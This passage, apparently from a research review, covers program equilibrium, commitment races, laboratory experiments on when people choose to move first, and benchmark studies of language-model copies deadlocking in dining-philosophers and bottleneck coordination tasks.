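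Fortnow also applies the method to a game in which a player who goes second can always win. Each of two players names an integer, and the player with the larger one gets 100, or each gets 50 if the numbers are equal. The game has no Nash equilibrium in the ordinary sense, since a player can always gain by naming a larger number. Two programs that each simulate the other and add 1 would run forever. In Fortnow's solution, each program names 1 if the other has the expected text, and otherwise simulates the other and adds 1. A player that deviates gets nothing, because it either runs forever or names a number that the other beats. If both keep to the program, each gets slightly less than 50.

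Penalising computation can also discourage useful thinking. Fortnow gives an example of a player whose payoff, before any penalty, is 1 whatever happens. Reading the other player's program would only bring a penalty, so this player acts immediately, and arrangements that need its cooperation fail. Fortnow's solutions are also fragile in the same way as Tennenholtz's, since both rely on recognising an expected text.

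### Simulating with a chance of stopping

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a program that still uses simulation but ensures that it ends. In the prisoner's dilemma, the program cooperates with a small probability ε without simulating its opponent. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one of them cooperates without simulating. Each program further up the chain copies that choice, so both players cooperate.

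If ε is 0.05, the expected length of the chain is 20 runs, made up of the original program and 19 simulations, and it exceeds 100 runs about 0.6% of the time. A smaller ε makes the chain longer, but a larger ε raises the average payoff of an opponent that always defects. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, and 4 for defecting against a cooperator. With these payoffs, an opponent that always defects gets 1 + 3ε on average against the program, which is 1.15 when ε is 0.05. Cooperation remains an equilibrium for any ε up to 2/3.

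The program responds to its opponent's behaviour, so an extra space in the opponent's text makes no difference. Oesterheld also shows that the program cooperates with several programs that rely on proofs.

*A failed solution to open-source game theory* notes that long running times are a weakness. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld agrees that much of the computation is wasted and suggests that a program could instead recognise the pattern, draw the depth of the chain at random, and calculate the result directly.

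The method is much less useful when copies want different roles. Suppose each copy in the two-period example publishes early with probability 0.05 without looking, and otherwise simulates the other and does the opposite. The chain still ends, but each step up the chain reverses the answer. If q is the probability that a copy publishes early, then

q = 0.05 + 0.95(1 − q),

so q is 0.51. The copies' simulations use separate random draws, so exactly one copy publishes early about half the time. After an average of 20 runs each, the copies have done no better than if each had tossed a coin.

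A program that always waits would exploit these simulating programs. The simulating copy would predict this and publish every time, so it would get 3 and the other would get 4. A pair of simulating programs is therefore not an equilibrium, because a player can gain by always waiting instead of predicting.

Simulation becomes harder with three or more players. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) explain that if each program simulates two others with probability 1 − ε, every run starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. If ε is 0.05, the average is 1.9, so the simulations can multiply without end. In their solution, a program draws its own position in the chain of simulations at random. It then runs the others with random numbers arranged so that they take earlier positions, which limits how deep the chain can go.

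If all the programs share a source of random numbers, this method can support any payoffs that give each player strictly more than the others could limit it to. Without a shared source, Cooper and colleagues prove that programs based on simulation cannot support all the payoffs that Tennenholtz's programs can. Sharing random numbers helps here because it makes the simulations stop together, but it doesn't help when the numbers are meant to make identical copies act differently.

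### Races to commit

The gain from refusing to predict creates the opposite pressure, to commit first. Daniel Kokotajlo, who calls the result a commitment race, considers agents that choose only by expected consequences. Such an agent gives in to any commitment it learns about, because giving in is then its best reply. It also gains by committing first if it expects others to give in. Each agent therefore wants to fix its choice before it learns what the others have fixed. "First" here depends on what each agent has learned about the other when it commits, and may not match the order in time.

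In chicken, the first driver to throw away the steering wheel wins, but if both throw theirs away without seeing the other do it, they crash. Kokotajlo also imagines two AI systems that each commit early to punishing anyone who bullies them. Their formulas for a fair bargain differ slightly, so each later regards the other's reasonable demand as bullying, and they end up in a conflict neither can leave. Both would have done better to think for longer, but each had a reason to commit first.

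Whether players wait for a prediction or try to commit first depends on which role has the higher payoff. The table compares the choices in the coding example with those in the games described earlier.

| What the players choose | Payoff for fixing it first | Payoff for predicting and replying | What happens if both want the better role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest integer | 0 | 100 | Each simulates the other without end |
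| Contents of the interface | 3 | 4 | Each simulates the other without end |
| Whether to publish or wait | 4 | 3 | Both commit to waiting |
| Which task to do | 2 | 1 | Both commit to the better task |
| Which of two equal formats to use | 1 | 1 | Neither role is better |

Players have a reason to keep thinking when they do better by responding to the other's choice, and a reason to stop when they do better by fixing their own. Both reasons apply in the coding example, because a copy benefits from knowing the other's interface but also from the other knowing that it will wait.

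Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that a race happens only if agents respond foolishly to commitments. Suppose two players can split $10 only if they agree, and one commits to demanding $6 when $5 would be fair. Yudkowsky would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the player making the demand would get less on average than the fair $5.

This policy would also work in the two-period coding example. If a fair coin would give each copy 3.5, a copy facing one that has committed to waiting should publish early with a probability just below 5/6. The committed copy would then average slightly less than 3.5. The responding copy would average about 2.67, less than the 3 it would get by always publishing early, so the policy makes sense only if it discourages copies from committing to wait.

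Kokotajlo largely agreed that rational agents would handle these cases well, but doubted that the systems people actually build would, especially early in their development. Another participant, who had worked on the problem since 2009, replied that nobody knew how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory.

Another objection was that a commitment works only if the other player sees it, so a player can remove the incentive to commit by refusing to look. For example, a blindfolded driver can't be influenced by the other driver throwing away the steering wheel. Kokotajlo replied that putting on a blindfold is itself a commitment, because the driver must then act on prior beliefs and the other driver can see the blindfold.

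Some participants thought that uncertainty would make agents reluctant to give up their options. Kokotajlo accepted this but argued that a race would still push them to commit earlier than would be best for everyone. One suggestion was that agents commit only to a procedure, such as agreeing on the facts when they meet and then applying a fair rule. They could then keep learning, but they would still need to choose the same rule, or at least compatible ones.

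Two identical copies have little to gain from such a race, because both would probably commit to waiting. A copy has more reason to race if it started earlier or has different instructions, because the other may then still be undecided.

### What language models can predict about their copies

These solutions assume that a program can read the other program exactly, and in some cases run it. A language model usually sees only what its copy has posted, and it cannot inspect their shared weights through introspection.

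Cooper and colleagues suggest that the theory could apply to language models if prompts, which people write and models interpret, take the place of programs. Two copies that could see each other's full prompts could check whether they had the same instructions, as Tennenholtz's programs do. But a different name or task description would make the prompts differ, so the copies would have to judge which differences mattered. A model also interprets its prompt less reliably than a computer executes code, so even identical prompts do not guarantee that the copies will follow their instructions.

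Proofs are a poor substitute because it may be difficult or impossible to prove what a large neural network will do, as Cooper and colleagues note. Simulation is more practical. With the right tools, A could send B's prompt to the same model and see how it responds. The simulation would still lack anything in B's context that A had not seen, and its response would be a fresh random draw. If B publishes with probability 0.18, repeated simulations can show A how often B publishes, but not whether B will publish this time.

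More often, a copy will predict the other's action by considering what it would do in the other's place. Later experiments measure how accurate such predictions are. Demski points out that any prediction made without running the actual computation may be wrong, and that this breaks the loop, since the predicted agent always adds some information of its own. Programs also limit how much text a language model can produce, so it must stop at some point. Two copies that only reason about each other are therefore unlikely to simulate each other endlessly. They are more likely to deliberate for a while and then settle on the same guess.

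Commitments between language models are also weaker than the theory assumes, because a copy that promises to wait can still change its mind. A copy could commit more strongly by ending its turn under a setting that restarts it only when a message arrives. It then can't reconsider until one does. If both copies do this before either has published, neither will restart unless someone else sends a message.

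## Experiments with people who could choose when to move

Economists have tested both the two-period games and the war of attrition on people in laboratories. Most of the subjects were students, who played for money over many rounds, often with a new partner each time. They rarely settled into the leader and follower roles that the theory predicts. Many waited, sometimes when waiting put them at a disadvantage.

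### Leading with a quantity

In *To commit or not to commit* (Huck, Müller and Normann, 1999; journal version 2002), 70 students in Berlin played the action commitment game. The experiment used the market from the earlier quantity example, where in theory L = 72, F = 36 and S = 64. Each student either fixed a quantity in period 1 or waited to see what the other player had done.

Thirty of the students played 30 rounds and could choose any whole number from 3 to 15. In the equilibria with one leader, the leader produces 12 and the follower produces 6. Because only whole numbers are allowed, there is also a symmetric equilibrium, in which each firm produces 10 early with probability 2/5 and otherwise waits.

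The students moved early 61% of the time, but they rarely chose 12 when they did. One firm led with 10 or 12 and the other made its best reply in only 5.4% of the 445 games. Both firms produced 8, the quantity for simultaneous play, in 14.4% of games. That was the most common of the patterns Huck and colleagues looked for, and 42% of games matched none of them.

Followers made it unprofitable to lead with a large quantity. A follower's best reply falls by half a unit for every extra unit the leader produces. In the second half of the experiment, followers instead produced about 0.44 units more for every extra unit. At that rate, a leader who produced 12 faced a follower producing about 9.9 instead of the best reply of 6. The leader earned about 25 instead of 72, and the follower about 21 instead of 36. Over all rounds, players earned 33 on average when they led with 12, 54 when they waited,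 and 59 when they produced 8 early.

The students seem to have learned from this. One student led with 12 in half of the rounds but produced 8 in each of the last ten. Quantities of 6 and 7, which earn both firms more if both choose them, rose from 10% of early choices in the first half to 24% in the second.

The other 40 students played ten rounds of a simpler version in which they could produce only 6, 8 or 12. They waited 66% of the time, and earned slightly more on average by waiting than by choosing any quantity early. Both firms produced 8 in 45% of games. In only 5% of games, one firm led with 12 and the other made its best reply. Early quantities clashed much less often than in the first version. Huck and colleagues concluded that trouble assigning the roles could not be the whole explanation, and that the students preferred equal outcomes to unequal ones.

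### Announcing the timing first

With binding announcements, theory predicts that both firms in this market will move early, so they don't have to settle who leads and who follows. *Endogenous timing in duopoly* (Fonseca, Müller and Normann, 2006) tested this prediction with 70 students in London over 30 rounds.

Among the 50 students who changed partners every round, the share of announcements made early rose from 57% in the first ten rounds to 72% in the last ten, well short of the predicted 100%. The rise had slowed by then. Among the 20 students who kept the same partner, about half of the announcements were early throughout.

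The profits of the students who changed partners help to explain why some kept announcing late.

| Role | Profit in theory | Average profit in the last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | 72 | 48.7 |
| Follower | 36 | 46.3 |
| Both early | 64 | 56.2 |
| Both late | 64 | 55.9 |

Against a rival that announced late, players earned 48.7 by announcing early and 55.9 by announcing late, so waiting was the best reply to waiting. Hamilton and Slutsky's proof that L cannot be below S assumes that followers make their best reply, and these followers did not. Followers could also punish a leader while losing little themselves. If the leader produced 10, a follower that produced one unit more than its best reply reduced its own profit by 1 and the leader's by 10.

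Announcing early still earned somewhat more overall, because most rivals also announced early. Some students who announced late wrote afterwards that they had wanted to react to the other firm's choice. Fonseca and colleagues also point out that the share of early moves was about the same as in the Berlin experiment, even though the incentives differed. A firm could only lose by announcing late in this game, whereas a firm that moved early in the Berlin game could only miss a chance to adapt.

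Students who kept the same partner may have used waiting to show that they did not intend to exploit each other. In the last ten rounds, pairs in which both students announced late produced 7.6 units each and earned 61.9, while pairs in which both announced early produced 9.7 each and earned 41.0.

### Firms with unequal costs

Van Damme and Hurkens had argued that the firm with lower costs should lead because it risks less by committing. *Playing Cournot although they shouldn't* (Fonseca, Huck and Normann, 2005) tested this idea in the action commitment game, with unit costs of 6 and 8. (Economists use "Cournot" to describe firms choosing quantities at the same time.) Thirty students played 300 games, and another 30 played a version in which they couldn't choose when to move.

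Only the low-cost firm moved early in 94 games, and only the high-cost firm did in 53. Both moved early in 107 and both waited in 46. Low-cost firms moved early more often, in 67% of games against 53% for high-cost firms, but the difference was not statistically significant and did not grow with experience.

Low-cost firms that moved early produced 9 units on average, the quantity theory predicts for simultaneous play. They chose the predicted leader's quantity of 13 only 8% of the time. This time followers mostly made their best replies. Fonseca and colleagues suggest that people mind unequal profits less when the firms have unequal costs. But if followers rarely punished leaders here, punishment cannot fully explain why so few firms led as predicted.

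### Prices, where each firm would rather follow

*Endogenous Price Leadership with Asymmetric Costs* (Fonseca, 2019) reports the experiment closest to the coding example. Two firms with unit costs of 2 and 8 set prices in the action commitment game. Here too, F is above L, which is above S. The table compares the theoretical profits with the average profits of students who changed partners every round.

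| Outcome for the firm | Low-cost firm, theory | Low-cost firm, observed | High-cost firm, theory | High-cost firm, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves early | 181 | 175 | 97 | 100 |
| Waits and follows | 196 | 184 | 100 | 105 |
| Both wait | 176 | 180 | 96 | 99 |

Both firms waited in 61% of these 900 games. The low-cost firm led in 23%, the high-cost firm led in 10%, and both moved early in 6%. In the round after both firms had waited, low-cost firms moved early only 18% of the time and high-cost firms only 8%.

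Roles were clearer in the six pairs that stayed together. The low-cost firm led in 44% of their games, although both firms waited in 43%. One pair used the second period to collude and repeatedly set the two prices that gave the highest combined profit.

Fonseca suggests that people waited partly to reduce their uncertainty about the other firm, and that waiting cost them little. Firms that moved early tended to set prices close to those in simultaneous play, so low-cost firms earned slightly less when they moved early than when both firms waited.

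The theoretical profits alone could produce a good deal of waiting, even if the students had no particular preference for it. If these firms announced their timing, each would move early with a probability of only 0.2 in the equilibrium with random choices, because leading adds so little to the profit from simultaneous play. Both firms would then wait in 64% of games and one would lead in 32%, close to the observed 61% and 33%. The comparison is imperfect, because the students played without announcements and low-cost firms moved early about twice as often as high-cost firms. It still suggests that mutual waiting should be less common in the coding example, where leading triples a copy's payoff from simultaneous play.

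### Why people move late

Inequality aversion, a dislike of earning more or less than the other player, explains much of what students did when they chose quantities. It explains why followers punished leaders who chose large quantities, why leaders chose smaller ones and why equal outcomes were common. Because it lowers the leader's profit, it can also explain why some students announced late.

But according to Fonseca and colleagues, a dislike of inequality cannot account for delay in the action commitment game. It also fits the price experiment badly. Profits in that experiment are most equal when the low-cost firm leads, so players who dislike inequality should favour that outcome, yet most randomly matched pairs waited.

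If people simply prefer waiting, that would explain delay in all these games. Fonseca, Müller and Normann cite work by Tykocinski and Ruffle, who found that people often postpone decisions they make alone, even when they learn nothing by waiting. This explanation is hard to test against the others because it gives no way to predict how strong the preference should be in a given game.

Low stakes may explain why students did not correct bad timing. In the experiment with unequal costs, firms that clashed by moving early would have earned only 12.5% more, about 35 pence, by waiting and making their best reply. But low stakes do not explain why students moved early or late to begin with. Profits are also just as insensitive to small errors in ordinary quantity games, where people usually learn to play close to the equilibrium.

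Carvalho and Santos-Pinto instead attribute the Berlin results to differences in how far ahead people reason. Their model produces simultaneous play in either period and early quantities between 8 and 12. With random error added, it reproduces the most important features of the data. Unlike inequality aversion, it accounts for delay in the action commitment game.

### Waiting and then ignoring what the other did

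A player who waits may not use what they learn. Kaplan, Ruffle and Shtudiner (2018) studied a two-player market entry game in *Cooperation through Coordination in Two Stages*. Each player privately receives a number from 1 to 5 and decides whether to enter the market. A player who enters alone earns their number, and a player who stays out earns nothing. If both enter, each earns a third of their number. A player always earns more in a single round by entering, but a pair earns most over time if only the player with the higher number enters.

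Students played in pairs that stayed together for 60 rounds. In one version, 86 students decided simultaneously. In another, 88 students could enter, stay out or wait in the first stage. Waiting was free, and those who waited saw the other student's choice before deciding. In a third, 80 students moved in a fixed order.

| Version | Neither enters | Both enter | Average profit per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
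| Simultaneous | 8.7% | 52.4% | 163.2 |
| Option to wait | 2.8% | 57.1% | 167.9 |
| Fixed order | 0.6% | 53.8% | 170.2 |

The option to wait nearly eliminated rounds in which neither player entered, but rounds in which both entered became slightly more common. Only the fixed order raised profits significantly above those of simultaneous play.

The average gain from waiting was small, but earnings varied widely between pairs. In the most common strategy, a student stayed out with a 1, waited with a 2 or 3 and entered with a 4 or 5. Students who followed it earned 95 each on average. But half of the pairs that could wait earned less than the average for pairs that could not wait. In the nine pairs with the lowest profits, students who had waited and seen their partner enter still entered 68% of the time with a 1, and every time with a 4 or 5.

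About six students waited almost regardless of their number and then entered 98% of the time, even more often than the students whose strategy was to enter immediately in every round. They earned only 69 each. *Waiting to Cooperate?* (Kaplan, Ruffle and Shtudiner, 2013), an earlier version of the paper with fewer subjects, gives reason to doubt that such players were punishing their partners. Students who had waited entered 80% of the time if their partner had also waited, but only 39% of the time if their partner had entered. Punishment would have produced the opposite pattern. These players more likely waited to look cooperative, but this failed, since their partners entered 90% of the time.

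In this game each player would rather enter than let the other enter, and the second stage forces a decision, so we can learn little about deadlock from the results. They do show that an option to wait helps only players who are willing to respond to what they see.

### Contributing to a public good

In theory, contributors to a public good compete to move first. In an experiment by Nosenzo and Sefton (2011), both players tended to wait instead, and contributions matched those in a simultaneous game. Summarizing this work, Kaplan and colleagues suggest that players waited because a first mover who contributed little risked punishment by the second player. As in games where players choose quantities, a follower willing to punish can remove the benefit of going first.

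People chose to move in sequence much more readily when one player knew something the other did not. Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2005) gave one of two contributors better information about the value of the public good and let the pair vote on whether to move in sequence. Kaplan and colleagues report that 81% of the decisions led to sequential moves, and that contributions were higher than in simultaneous games. The uninformed player can judge from the informed player's contribution whether the good is worth paying for.

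Letting players choose when to move also helped in other experiments with private information. In work on investment by Ziegelmeyer and colleagues, players with better information tended to move first and the others imitated them, much as in Chamley and Gale's model. Brindisi and Hyndman (2011), in *The Effect of Endogenous Timing on Coordination Under Asymmetric Information*, found that subjects did significantly better when they could choose when to invest. The chance to learn from early investors affected behaviour more than the reassurance that somebody else had already committed.

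### How long people hold out

A two-period game can't show how long people would wait if nothing forced them to move. In *Less fighting than expected*, Hörisch and Kirchkamp (2008) ran wars of attrition in which two players competed for a prize of 100. Each player lost a fixed amount per second, and knew their own rate but only the possible range of the other's. In some sessions, players watched a running clock and stopped it when they wanted to give up. In others, they typed in the longest time they would hold out.

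In equilibrium, players with lower costs hold out longer. If costs are spread evenly between 2.2 and 4.4 per second, as in several sessions, a player who loses 3.85 per second should give up after 7 seconds, one who loses 3.3 after 18 seconds and one who loses 2.75 after 42 seconds. The subjects gave up sooner than in equilibrium, most clearly when they watched the clock. Risk aversion is one possible reason, since it makes every player give up sooner in equilibrium.

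In *War of Attrition*, Oprea, Wilson and Zillante (2013) found closer agreement with theory in 3,800 contests between firms in an overcrowded market. The less efficient firm usually left first, and exit times were close to predictions. It made no difference whether the instructions described the payoffs as gains or losses.

Both experiments suggest that people can end a war of attrition without excessive delay when each has a private cost. They did not test the theoretical prediction that identical players wait for a random time, moving at the rate c/(F − L).

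Bilodeau, Childs and Mestelman (2004) had groups of three, who knew each other's costs, play a volunteer's dilemma, in which everybody benefits once one player pays to provide something. In the only equilibrium where no player believes a threat that another would not carry out, somebody volunteers immediately. Hörisch and Kirchkamp report that the players waited substantially longer.

### What carries over to copies of a model

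One firm led in a third to a half of the games in the duopoly experiments, which might suggest that people have some skill at taking different roles. For comparison, the last column of the table shows how often one firm would lead if the two players chose their timing independently, each moving early as often as players in that role did on average.

| Experiment | One firm led | Expected from independent choices |
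|---|---|---|
| Quantities from 3 to 15 | 47% | 48% |
| Quantities of 6, 8 or 12 | 47% | 45% |
| Announced timing, changing partners, last ten rounds | 35% | 40% |
| Announced timing, same partner, last ten rounds | 42% | 50% |
| Quantities, unequal costs | 49% | 49% |
| Prices, changing partners | 33% | 36% |
| Prices, same partner | 49% | 51% |

People took different roles about as often as chance would produce, and never much more often. They chose differently partly because they had different habits. In the longer Berlin experiment, five of the 30 students almost always moved early, three almost always waited, and the rest varied from round to round. When a habitual early mover met a habitual waiter, the game had a leader without either of them arranging it.

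Copies can move early as often as people do and still never produce a leader. Suppose a model always moves early in 61% of situations and always waits in the other 39%. Two copies in the same situation would both move early 61% of the time and both wait 39% of the time. If each copy instead chose randomly and independently, moving early with probability 0.61, one would lead 48% of the time, as happened with the students. Average behaviour in one session therefore doesn't show how two copies will behave together.

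Some human reasons for waiting may not apply to copies. Two copies that care only about a user's finished program have no reason to punish each other for leading or to mind which gets the larger payoff. Leading would then keep its advantage over simultaneous play, even though that advantage disappeared among the students.

People can also use a known order of moves as a tie-breaker, even when they cannot see each other's moves. *Virtual Observability in Sequential Play* (Capra, Holt and Lin, 2025) describes a 1993 experiment by Cooper and colleagues in which two players wanted to coordinate but preferred different outcomes. When they moved simultaneously, their choices came to resemble random play. When both knew who had moved first, but the second mover had not seen the first move, they tended to settle on the outcome the first mover preferred.

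The effect depends on the game. In their own experiments, Capra and colleagues found that knowing the order changed choices in a game where each player gains by claiming slightly less than the other. First movers made the equilibrium claim 37% of the time, against 15% for second movers. The order made no difference in a game about trust. The coordination result is more useful for two copies. If both know which session started first, they could use that to settle their roles before either has seen the other's work, provided they interpret it the same way.

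## Experiments with language models that could wait

A few researchers have put language models in games where players can wait. In three studies, models played with copies of themselves and sometimes got stuck in all three. In two of these studies, the players share a goal, so no player gains by following rather than leading, and standoffs happen because the players have trouble settling who does what. Only the third study, on the war of attrition, used a game with a second-mover advantage. All the models that played these games date from 2025.

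### Five copies that reach for a fork at once

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests language models on the dining philosophers problem that Lehmann and Rabin studied, with five copies of one model at the table and forks instead of chopsticks. In each of 30 steps, a copy can grab its left or right fork, put down what it holds, or wait. A copy that ends a step with two forks eats a meal and returns both. If two copies reach for the same fork, the lower-numbered copy gets it. The copies are prompted to avoid deadlock, eat as many meals as possible between them, and share the meals fairly.

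An episode counts as a deadlock if, at the end of any step, all five forks are taken and no copy holds two. When the copies act simultaneously, they can reach this state in one step if they all grab the fork on the same side. The measure is strict because the copies could still put their forks down in the next step. An episode also counts as a deadlock if it reaches step 30 before every copy has eaten a target number of meals.

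The table gives the results when the copies could not send messages. The meal counts are averages per episode for the whole group.

| Model | Deadlock, acting simultaneously | Meals | Deadlock, taking turns | Meals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 13.4 | 0% | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 13.7 | 60% | 2.3 |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 13.1 | 25% | 3.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 8.1 | 0% | 2.8 |
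| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 4.4 | 0% | 1.7 |
| Random play | 13% | 9.1 | 0% | 1.4 |

Each rate comes from only 20 or 30 episodes. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2 under simultaneous action runs from 11% to 47%, and the one for random play from 5% to 30%, so the true rates may not differ. Copies of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 ate about 50% more meals than random players, although they deadlocked at least as often.

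When Hasan and BusiReddyGari removed the goals from the prompt and left only the rules, copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash deadlocked in all 20 episodes without eating any meals. One would expect this if the copies reasoned alike and all grabbed the same side first.

With ten philosophers instead of five, deadlock fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 17% for Llama 4 Maverick. Ten copies that always acted in unison would deadlock as easily as five, so these copies must have sometimes acted differently. A larger group is more likely to include a copy that does something different, which can leave a fork free. With three philosophers, even random play deadlocked about 60% of the time. The trend suggests that pairs of copies would deadlock more often than larger groups, but the study did not test pairs.

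### Waiting when others had already moved

In the sequential version, the copies act in a fixed order, and each sees the forks as the previous copy left them. This removes most of the difficulty, and three of the five models never deadlocked. But Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 60% of episodes, slightly more often than when its copies acted simultaneously.

In these failures, no copy of Claude held two forks or put one down. The copies spent about 36% of their actions waiting, compared with 11% for Gemini 2.5 Flash in episodes without deadlock. Nearly all the Claude copies' other actions were failed attempts to grab a fork, and this continued until the 30 steps ran out. Grok 4.1 showed a milder form of this pattern. Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that both models tend to wait by default when they take turns. They expect that a higher sampling temperature or a prompt discouraging waiting would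 help, but tried neither.

A fixed order of turns does not guarantee that any copy leads, because a copy can use its turn to wait. Two copies on a channel could both keep waiting if a scheduler gave one the first turn without requiring it to publish.

The 60% figure is less reliable than it looks, though. Gemini's five copies ate an average of only 1.7 meals between them when taking turns, so all five can have eaten in at most about a third of episodes. Under the stated rule about reaching step 30, most of Gemini's episodes should have counted as deadlocks too, yet its rate is 0%, while Claude's copies ate more and have a rate of 60%. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of whether one copy or all five act in each step. The low meal counts suggest one, which would leave each copy only six turns before the time limit. The action records are good evidence that Claude Opus 4.5 waited a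 lot, but they can't show that its copies would have waited forever.

### Messages, rules and random timing

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then tried to prevent deadlock when models acted simultaneously. They tested one round of messages on every model, but tested the other changes below only on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had failed most often. The table gives the results for Gemini.

| Change to the game or prompt | Deadlock | Meals |
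|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 4.4 |
| One round of messages per step | 87% | 4.2 |
| Three rounds of messages before each action | 0% | 16.7 |
| Five rounds of messages before each action | 5% | 16.0 |
| Advice to predict the neighbours' actions | 5% | 17.6 |
| Advice to wait at irregular times | 0% | 8.3 |
| Ordering rule | 0% | 22.0 |

The first two rows are based on 30 episodes each and the others on 20 each. Even with no deadlocks in 20 episodes, the true deadlock rate could be as high as 16%.

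One round of messages made no clear difference to Gemini's deadlock rate, and Llama 4 Maverick's rose from 77% to 93%, which could be chance. Three rounds eliminated deadlock for Gemini. Hasan and BusiReddyGari explain that the copies need several rounds to agree on different roles, but there may be a simpler reason why one round didn't help. They describe the single round as taking place before the copies act, but their printed prompt asks for a message and an action in the same reply. If the experiment ran that way, no copy could read a message until after its first grab, when all five might already hold a fork.

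Even with three rounds, the copies followed their stated plans only 76% of the time. That was enough to prevent deadlock here, perhaps because one departure from a plan doesn't necessarily block the whole table. Two copies deciding who publishes first have less room for error. The extra rounds also required four to five times as many calls to the model.

Under the ordering rule, even-numbered copies always reached for the right fork first, and odd-numbered copies for the left. All 20 episodes ended with 22 meals, so the copies seem to have followed the rule without variation. The rule was efficient but not fair, since it divided the meals less evenly than any other condition.

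The advice on timing was to sometimes wait a turn or two when both forks were free, instead of always grabbing one. This prevented deadlock but caused delay, much as happens when copies publish with a low probability in each period. The copies ate slightly less than random players did.

The paper describes this prompt inconsistently. Its methods section and the printed prompt give every copy the same advice about waiting. Its results section attributes the low number of meals to an "asymmetric rule" that disadvantages philosopher 0, but the printed prompt contains no such rule. The 0% was probably measured with the advice about waiting, but a reader cannot be certain.

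The advice to predict the neighbours is also not a pure test of reasoning, because it tells the copy to consider waiting if everyone is likely to grab at the same time. Five copies that reasoned identically from this advice would all wait. The copies deadlocked in only one of 20 episodes, so their answers must have differed often enough for at least one of them to eat.

### Two agents at a bottleneck

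*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra et al., 2026) introduces two tasks in which one agent must lead and the other must follow. Both agents receive the same score, which falls by a point each turn.

Narrow Tunnel, modelled on a standoff between two driverless cars, is a row of five tiles. The agents start at opposite ends and have to swap places, but the middle tile holds only one agent. Each turn, both agents choose at the same time to go left, right or stay put. If both try to enter the middle tile, neither moves. The best pairs scored −5.

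In Brittle Bridge, both agents start on the same side of a bridge five tiles long. If both are on it for more than one turn in a row, it collapses and they lose 1,000 points, so one agent has to wait while the other crosses. The best pairs scored −9. For both tasks, Hayler and colleagues count a score of −20 or lower as a failure.

In one set of experiments, two instances of the same model chose their moves turn by turn. They had the same instructions but different roles, and the program always took the most probable token. The prompt asked them to play well with independently developed partners. Hayler and colleagues also tried telling models that their partner was identical, but they did this only in a different game.

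The researchers also tested a short text of general coordination advice against relying on arbitrary conventions, including any division of roles that two similar players could just as well swap. Each result in the table comes from 50 episodes.

| Task and model | Failures | Average score | Failures with advice | Average score with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel, Grok 4.1 Fast | 0% | −5.6 | 0% | −5.9 |
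| Tunnel, GPT-5.2 | 2% | −8.9 | 2% | −8.4 |
| Bridge, Grok 4.1 Fast | 14% | −149.7 | 30% | −15.9 |
| Bridge, GPT-5.2 | 10% | −13.0 | 10% | −13.7 |

Copies of both models nearly always got through the tunnel, though GPT-5.2 lost about four turns on the way. The tunnel is the easier task because the agents start at different ends, which gives them an obvious label, and a collision loses them only one turn. On the bridge, they start in the same place and a collision can be final.

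The average scores also show how the copies failed on the bridge. One collapse in 50 episodes lowers the average by 20 points. Without the advice, Grok 4.1 Fast failed seven times, and its average of −149.7 is what seven collapses would produce. With the advice it failed 15 times, but its average of −15.9 is too high to include even one collapse, so all 15 failures came from lost time. Hayler and colleagues report that the agents deadlocked, each waiting for the other to step onto the bridge.

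So the advice led copies that would have moved at the same time to wait for each other instead. Grok's average score improved greatly because a collapse lowers the score much more than a delay does, but its copies got stuck twice as often as they had previously collapsed the bridge. They got stuck because any division of roles on the bridge could be reversed, so the advice discourages the arrangement that would solve the task. GPT-5.2 failed five times with the advice and five times without it, and its averages show that all ten failures were delays.

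### Programs written before the game

In other experiments, each model wrote a program for both players in advance, which allowed three kinds of pairing. In self-play, the two players run code that the model wrote for both at once, so copies don't have to coordinate. In same-model pairs, each player's code comes from a separate run of one model, which is closer to two copies that cannot talk. Mixed pairs combine programs by different models. The table shows how often each kind of pair failed without the advice.

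| Model | Tunnel: self-play | Tunnel: same model | Tunnel: mixed | Bridge: self-play | Bridge: same model | Bridge: mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 8% | 1% | 1% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0% | 0% | 12% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0% | 0% | 12% | 0% | 0% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 67% | 31% | 62% | 0% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 33% | 33% | 23% | 58% | 49% | 34% |
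| Average | 7% | 20% | 17% | 24% | 10% | 18% |

GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast wrote compatible programs in separate runs almost every time, so copies of these models seem to arrive at the same rule without communicating. Claude Opus 4.5 was an exception in the tunnel, where all six of its programs worked in self-play but two of the three same-model pairs failed. The failed pairs' scores work out at about −100 each, which suggests that the players never got past each other.

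The reasoning that the models wrote alongside their programs shows how this can happen. A program by Claude Opus 4.5 makes the player heading right give way, while one by GPT-5.2 lets that player go first. If Claude's program starts on the left and GPT-5.2's on the right, each waits for the other to go first. If the programs swap ends, the same disagreement makes both try to enter the middle tile at the same moment, turn after turn.

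On the bridge, a program by Grok 4.1 Fast always sends player 0 across first. This is fast when the partner follows the same rule. Grok's programs scored −9 in self-play but averaged −173 in mixed pairs. A program by GPT-5.2 instead waits for a random time at the start until only one player has stepped onto the bridge. GPT-5.2's programs were slower in self-play, at −13, but averaged −24 in mixed pairs, the best of the five models. Randomising takes a few more turns but depends less on the partner's rule.

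DeepSeek V3.2 tried to break the tie by comparing the players' past moves and letting the one whose record came first alphabetically lead. That rule can't pick a leader while both players have made the same moves, which is when they need one. The model's programs failed on the bridge 58% of the time even in self-play.

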